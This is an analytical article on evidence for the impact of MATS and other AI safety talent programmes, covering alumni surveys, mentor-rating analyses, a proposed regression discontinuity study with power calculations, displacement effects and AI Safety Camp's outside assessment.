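The table is the better guide, although skills lead résumé by only two responses, which means little. Adding résumé, connections and references together would support the summary, but it might count the same people two or three times. In 2024, too, alumni more often said MATS had helped them in job applications through skills (49%) than through credentials employers would recognise (38%).

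The distinction matters because a better résumé may only change which of two equally good candidates gets a job. However, a credible reference also saves employers time and can help them avoid a bad hire.

According to the site, alumni chose whether to respond, engaged and successful alumni are overrepresented, and the results are best treated as an upper bound on the impact of MATS. That is a sensible rough guide, but the results aren't strictly an upper bound, because the analysis counted blank answers as "no", which would make some outcomes look rarer than they were. The site also doesn't give the number of alumni who received the survey, so it isn't possible to calculate limits like those for 2024.

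### Selection or speed

In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part in MATS without a stipend. An evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety talent programmes in 2026 thought this might be the most significant finding in the analysis. People willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so their later careers may reflect MATS's selection process more than the programme's effect on them.

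The worry is reasonable, but the stipend answer is weak evidence for it. MATS also provided housing, food and an office, so scholars would still have received support without a stipend. When MATS asked some alumni from an earlier survey why their minimum was so low, they mentioned these benefits, as well as savings, other funding and jobs they could return to. Alumni might also have been willing to come for free because they believed that MATS offered something they could not get elsewhere, which would be evidence against the worry. And all of them answered after the programme, when they already knew how valuable it had been for them.

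Scholars' stated plans at the start of the winter 2023-24 programme are better evidence of selection. Up to 37% expected to be doing alignment research anyway, so a later job in alignment is weak evidence that MATS got them into the field.

Ryan Kidd, now the CEO of MATS, replied to the audit that the programme's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it doesn't aim for every hire to be one that wouldn't have happened without it. MATS had made a similar argument in 2023, when it wrote that it probably did more good by accelerating researchers than the immediate hiring of alumni would show.

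In an earlier comment, Kidd explained the emphasis on speed. Training a researcher takes a long time, many drop out, and much of the knowledge has to come from a small number of mentors. Many rejected applicants are already proficient researchers or engineers who can't find a better option. Kidd imagines that without MATS, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails.

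If Kidd is right, MATS can still have an effect on someone who would have entered the field anyway, but a smaller one. Suppose only the next five years of work matter. Bringing in someone who would never have entered the field then adds five years of work, and bringing someone in six months early adds half a year. Speeding up a cohort of 60 by six months would add 30 years, as much as bringing in six people who would otherwise have stayed out, assuming they all do equally good work.

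The alumni survey gives little evidence on whether MATS achieves this. It did not report how much sooner alumni got their first job in AI safety. Its only general figures on speed concern publications, which 10% of alumni said MATS had accelerated by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. Assuming nobody chose both answers, that is 12 people if the percentages are of the 49 who had published, or 17 if they are of all 72 respondents. Counting only the minimum each answer implies, the average gain is 0.10 × 6 + 0.14 × 1 = 0.74 months, or about three weeks.

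That average could be far too low. Alumni who thought their publication would never have happened without MATS had no reason to say MATS sped it up, and an answer of ">6 months" could mean two years. But the average doesn't test Kidd's main claim. To test it, MATS would need the date each scholar started their first safety job, and the same dates for similar people who did not take part.

In the same 2026 discussion, Kidd cited the 2024 figures and said that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis. MATS does not appear to have published it as of early December 2026.

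## 2026: analyses of mentor ratings and proposals for comparison groups

The retrospectives and alumni surveys did not establish whether mentors' separate scores measure separate qualities, or how scholars compare with similar people who never joined MATS. The unsigned website *MATS fellow selection* has data on the first question from mentor evaluations of cohorts 6 to 9, which ran from summer 2024 to early 2026. An evaluation specialist audited 17 AI safety talent programmes in 2026 and reported on the Effective Altruism Forum that none had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who had not taken part.

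### One score or four

Mentors in these cohorts scored each scholar on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment (roughly, commitment to reducing the risk from AI). *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a page on the site, reports a principal component analysis of these scores for 76 to 106 scholars per cohort. The first component is the weighted combination of the four scores that captures the most variation between scholars. It accounted for 60% to 69% of the variance, and all four scores had roughly equal weight in it.

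If every pair of scores has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share of the variance is

$$\frac{1 + 3r}{4}$$

A share of 60% therefore implies an average correlation of about 0.47, and 69% implies about 0.59. A scholar one standard deviation above average on one quality would tend to be about half a standard deviation above average on the others.

Mentors probably distinguish at least two things when they rate scholars, so the site's unnamed analysts went too far in concluding that mentors largely rate on a single axis, which they called a halo effect. If the scores contained only an overall impression and random noise, the three components after the first would split the remaining variance about evenly, at 10% to 13% each. Instead, the second took 21% to 23% and the third only 6% to 11%.

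The overall factor doesn't have to be a halo effect either. People who know the field well may really execute research better, and committed people may learn more. To see what it would take to separate the two explanations, suppose that mentor *m* gives scholar *i* this score for quality *k*:

$$x_{ikm} = t_{ik} + h_{im} + e_{ikm}$$

Here *t* is the scholar's true level, *h* is how far the mentor's general impression pushes all of that scholar's scores up or down, and *e* is noise. If each score has a variance of 1 and the three parts are independent, the correlation between two qualities *k* and *l* is

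$$\text{Cov}(t_k, t_l) + \text{Var}(h)$$

when one mentor gives both scores, but only Cov(*t<sub>k</sub>*, *t<sub>l</sub>*) when two independent mentors give one each. Suppose the first correlation is 0.55. If the second is 0.50, the qualities really go together, and if it is 0.10, most of the overlap is halo.

Nobody can calculate the second correlation when each scholar has only one mentor. Some scholars had more than one evaluation, and the analysts averaged them. If different people wrote those evaluations independently, MATS may already have enough data for a rough test.

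Average scores are also an unreliable measure of whether cohorts are improving. They stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in all four cohorts, although MATS had become much more selective since its early years and has said that mentors' ratings consistently rose. Scholars may not have improved, or mentors may have come to expect more of them.

### What predicts a high rating

Many applicants took a standard coding test from the company CodeSignal. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compared their scores with admission decisions and later mentor evaluations. An admitted applicant had a 70% to 78% chance of having outscored a randomly chosen rejected one. Among admitted scholars, however, test scores were almost uncorrelated with mentor evaluations.

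The analysts also tried to predict the evaluations from a wider set of application data, including education, reviewers' judgements of research experience and, in later cohorts, publication record. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports the share of variance explained and lists 57, 67 and 55 scholars in the three cohorts.

| | Cohort 6 | Cohort 7 | Cohort 8 | Cohort 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
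| Share of variance in the first component | 62% | 60% | 66% | 69% |
| Implied average correlation between scores | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Chance that an admitted applicant outscored a rejected one on coding | – | 71% | 70% | 78% |
| Correlation of coding score with mentor evaluation | – | −0.11 | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Variance in evaluations explained by application data | – | 8% | 34% | 26% |

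The pooled estimate of the three coding correlations is about −0.09, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.15, so a strong positive correlation among admitted scholars is unlikely. The analysts recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

That may be right, but these figures can't show that the test has no predictive value for applicants in general, because only admitted people have mentor evaluations. If coding scores had a correlation of 0.5 with later performance across all applicants, and MATS admitted the top 10% on that test alone, the correlation among those admitted would be only about 0.23. MATS actually used the test alongside other evidence, which distorts the correlation further. Someone who got in despite a weak coding score had probably impressed reviewers in some other way, and this can push the correlation among admitted scholars to zero or below.

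Noise in the ratings also makes applications look less predictive than they are. If half the variance in mentors' scores comes from their strictness, their mood or luck with the project, an application that predicted 50% of the variation in true performance would explain only 25% of the variation in scores.

The number of predictors creates a bias in the opposite direction, inflating the share of variance explained. The regressions seem to use five predictors for cohort 7 and nine for each later cohort. Five useless predictors would explain about 9% of the variance among 57 people by chance, so the 8% for cohort 7 is no evidence of predictive power. The standard correction lowers the other two figures from 34% and 26% to about 23% and 12%. The page's summary puts the share below 25%, which is wrong for the raw figures but happens to fit the corrected ones.

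A student group at Yale had the same problem with its effective altruism fellowship. According to *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, the organisers found no evidence after two years that their interview scores predicted how engaged fellows would be. A commenter suggested measuring engagement among everyone who had applied. The organisers had admitted everyone they interviewed that autumn, which would allow a fairer test. MATS can't get mentor evaluations for people it rejected, but it could find out what they went on to do.

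### How stable are judgements of promise?

LawrenceC's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), which urges newcomers not to take rejection too seriously, includes a small exercise by an anonymous senior researcher. The researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who were already motivated by AI safety, and scored how promising each had seemed then and how promising each seemed now. On a ten-point scale, the average change was 0.05, and the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37. The two people who now looked most promising had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

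How noisy this is depends on how much the scores varied between people. The post doesn't report that variation, except that most scores were between 5 and 8. If both sets of scores had a standard deviation of 1, a standard deviation of 1.37 for the changes would imply a correlation of only about 0.06 between first and later impressions. With a standard deviation of 1.5 for both sets, the correlation would be about 0.58.

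The audit used this exercise to argue that ranking applicants near an admission cutoff is close to random, but did not mention that the researcher had reconstructed the earlier scores from memory. For that reason, the researcher warned against taking the result too seriously. Knowing how people turned out may have made the remembered scores closer to the current ones, in which case the real first impressions were even less reliable. But these impressions usually came from a single meeting, and a mentor who has worked with a scholar for weeks should judge more accurately.

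### The audit and its proposed study

The auditor, who was new to AI safety, used AI to search the 17 programmes' public material and then checked every figure against the live page. Only two programmes published a response rate for the survey behind their outcome claims, and one published a full cost per outcome. None had specified its outcome measures before a cohort ran. The auditor considered MATS one of the most transparent of the group.

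The proposed remedy was a regression discontinuity study, which compares people just above and just below an admission cutoff. It would work as follows:

1. Take each applicant's score from before the admission decision, and find the cutoff.
2. Define the outcomes in advance. The auditor suggested full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a secondary outcome.
3. Look up these outcomes for admitted and near-miss applicants on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so that the study doesn't depend on who answers a survey.
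4. Plot outcomes against scores, and estimate how far the outcome jumps at the cutoff.

For a score *S* and a cutoff *c*, the last step can use the regression

$$Y = \alpha + \tau D + \beta(S - c) + \gamma D(S - c) + \varepsilon$$

where *Y* is the outcome and *D* is 1 for people above the cutoff and 0 for people below it. The terms with *β* and *γ* allow for the fact that applicants with higher scores may do better anyway. The jump, *τ*, is the effect of admission on people at the cutoff, provided that nothing else changes there and that nobody can nudge a favoured applicant over the line.

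Programmes would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their scores in this way. A commenter also recommended publishing the analysis plan beforehand and having someone record applicants' careers without knowing who had been admitted. Otherwise, a programme could analyse the data privately and publish the results only if they were favourable.

A more basic problem is that MATS's clearest numerical cutoff is too low for a useful comparison of applicants on either side of it. For the summer 2026 cohort, about 600 applicants with the highest composite scores on the empirical track advanced to the final stage, but *MATS fellow selection* found that mentors almost never ranked those in the lowest tenths of this group. Applicants just above the cutoff were therefore hardly more likely to enter MATS than those just below it, so a study comparing them would have almost no effect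 to detect.

The useful comparison is between the last applicant to get an offer from a mentor and the first who didn't. MATS made about 120 offers for the summer 2026 cohort and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list. The waitlisted applicants are a natural comparison group, but ranks from different mentors aren't equivalent. Mentors also see interviews and work tests that the site's regressions left out, so their rankings may contain more information than the weak predictions from application data suggest.

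Rejected applicants can also reapply. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of applicants to that cohort had applied before. If some narrowly rejected applicants enter MATS a year later, part of the comparison group will also have received the treatment. The usual solution is to keep everyone in the group they were assigned to by the first decision. This measures the effect of being admitted at that decision, and probably understates the effect of taking part in MATS.

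### How many people it would take

The simplest version skips the regression and compares the share of each group working on AI safety. With *n* people in each group and a base rate of *p*, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 admitted and 100 near-miss applicants and a base rate of 50%, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect is about 20 percentage points. With 30 in each group, it is about 36 points. To detect a difference of 10 points, the study would need nearly 400 people in each group.

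A regression discontinuity needs about four times as many people as a simple comparison if scores are spread evenly on both sides of the cutoff, because it has to separate the jump from the slope. With 100 people in each group, it would detect only a jump of 40 points or more. The auditor recognised that most programmes were too small for this and preferred to pool several of them, with a simple comparison as the fallback. The simple comparison is more precise, but it is biased in the programme's favour if mentors can tell who is better.

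In the discussion, an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism worried that a study this small would lead people to conclude that a programme didn't work. Another commenter replied that failing to find a significant difference isn't evidence of no difference. If 60 of the 100 admitted applicants and 50 of the 100 near-misses were working on AI safety, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −4 to +24 percentage points. That would rule out the largest claims for the programme, but not smaller benefits or no effect at all.

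Measuring the time until someone's first safety job might help, since MATS mainly tries to get people into the field faster. The auditor pointed out that this time is observable. If it had a standard deviation of nine months, a simple comparison with 100 people in each group could detect whether MATS shortened it by about three and a half months. People who never take a safety job would complicate the analysis, but measuring it comes much closer to testing what MATS says it does.

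### Objections to comparison groups

Someone who had worked with ML4Good, which trains newcomers to AI safety, objected that a study at the cutoff would miss most of the impact. They expected that in a group of 15, the best three participants would often matter more than the other 12 combined and would never be near the cutoff. The employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism raised a similar concern. The auditor replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to find a job in AI safety without help, so the programme may make the most difference for applicants near the cutoff.

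The reply works better for jobs than for the rarer outcomes that MATS cares about most. A brilliant applicant may be sure to find a job but still need MATS to meet a co-founder. A study of applicants near the cutoff can help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but it can't show whether the first 60 were worth funding.

Another commenter proposed randomising one admissions round among the best applicants. Kidd objected that advanced AI might be only a few years away, so every cohort mattered, and that a weaker choice of scholars could waste top mentors' time. Mentors, whom Kidd called "MATS' main client", are volunteers, and MATS cannot make them work with people they don't want. Kidd also noted that the most important results, such as new organisations, take 6 to 18 months to appear.

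These are good reasons not to randomise the whole cohort. But a mentor who can't choose between two applicants could toss a coin and still get someone they wanted. MATS has almost as many mentors as scholars, so the toss would often be for a mentor's only place, and few mentors might agree to it. If 20 did, each cohort would provide 20 pairs, and MATS would need several cohorts to learn much.

As the auditor replied, none of Kidd's points is an argument against looking back at earlier cohorts. Mentors have already chosen those scholars, and the admission decisions for summer 2025 were made roughly 18 months ago.

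Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, MATS's main funder, had investigated the programme's impact in detail several times but had never published the results. These investigations may explain the funder's confidence, but they can't give others a reason to share it while they remain unpublished. A commenter added that choosing the best available grant differs from measuring a programme's effects. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable, but thought it would need expertise in AI safety strategy that is hard to hire.

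Leaf, which runs courses for talented teenagers and is not one of the 17 programmes, has already made the simpler comparison. Three months after its 2023 residential programme, it compared accepted applicants with narrowly rejected ones, adjusting for differences between them. Its managing director wrote in *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* that the results were broadly disappointing for the money spent, and Leaf stopped prioritising residential programmes as a result. Three months is a short follow-up, but the study was feasible for a small organisation.

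Soon after the audit, ML4Good published its own impact assessment, which included a response rate and a full cost per outcome. It said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort. As of early December 2026, none of the 17 audited programmes appears to have published data from a comparison group.

### Displacement

Even a perfect study of applicants could overstate the benefit to the field. Suppose 100 admitted and 100 near-miss applicants compete for 100 AI safety jobs, and without MATS each group would get 50. If MATS helps its scholars get 60 and the near-misses get 40, the study will find a 20-point effect, although no more people are working on AI safety than there would be without MATS.

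The auditor therefore set two conditions for counting a placement as growth: the person would not otherwise have got there, and the employer would not otherwise have found someone equally good. The second condition is less likely to be met if junior researchers are plentiful. In a review that the audit cites, Weronika Żurek estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research programmes in 2026, and suggested that the field was shorter of senior mentors, experienced operators and grantmakers.

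Employers are the best people to ask about this. The auditor suggested asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. Managers may be reluctant to admit that the runner-up was nearly as good, but they know who it was. They could also estimate how much time MATS's selection had saved them.

In 2026, MATS interviewed employers across the field, including labs, think-tanks, non-profits and government bodies, about the skills they needed. It described the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. The interviews suggest that MATS has the contacts to ask employers about particular hires.

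### Expert review and the AI Safety Camp assessment

Kidd suggested that a panel of experts could judge scholars' research at the end of the programme, which would avoid waiting for careers to develop. MATS already has reviewers' scores for scholars' research plans, but *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that these correlated only weakly with mentor evaluations, at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in cohorts 7, 8 and 9. Their correlations with whether scholars later published were all close to zero, though cohort 9 had finished only weeks before the analysis.

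The analysts took this as a reason to prefer mentor evaluations. But a disagreement between two measures doesn't by itself show which is wrong, and reviewers may have been judging something that mentors overlooked. Writing a plan is also much easier than doing the research it describes.

Reviewing finished work would be more informative, especially if the experts didn't know who had written it. To estimate the effect of MATS, the panel would also need papers from the same period by applicants MATS narrowly rejected. Some of those applicants would have nothing to submit, and a study that left them out would compare scholars only with the most successful of the group. The experts might also recognise some papers, or credit a scholar with the mentor's idea.

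AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into project teams with a research mentor, was the only one of the 17 programmes to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Holton and Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research carried out the assessment and disclosed that both of Arb's directors were alumni of the camp. Their survey reached only about 10% of participants, so they also researched the careers of 101 people from three earlier camps without relying on survey answers.

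Of these, 21 had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before, excluding work from the camp itself. After removing people who already had research experience in AI or related fields, the assessors found eight (7.9%) whose careers had plausibly changed direction. In the survey, 4 of 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal. That is 17% of respondents, or 1.6% of all 249 participants if nobody else would have said so. The assessors settled on an estimate of 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence.

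They then assumed 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000. This gave a central cost range of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, and $6,000 to $60,000 when they combined the extreme assumptions. For comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund was paying about $53,000 a year for each person it funded to build their skills.

The career search does not depend on people answering surveys, but the assessors still had to judge who would have entered the field without the camp. They acknowledged that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety. If half of the eight would have started publishing anyway, the rate would fall to 4% and the cost per researcher would double.
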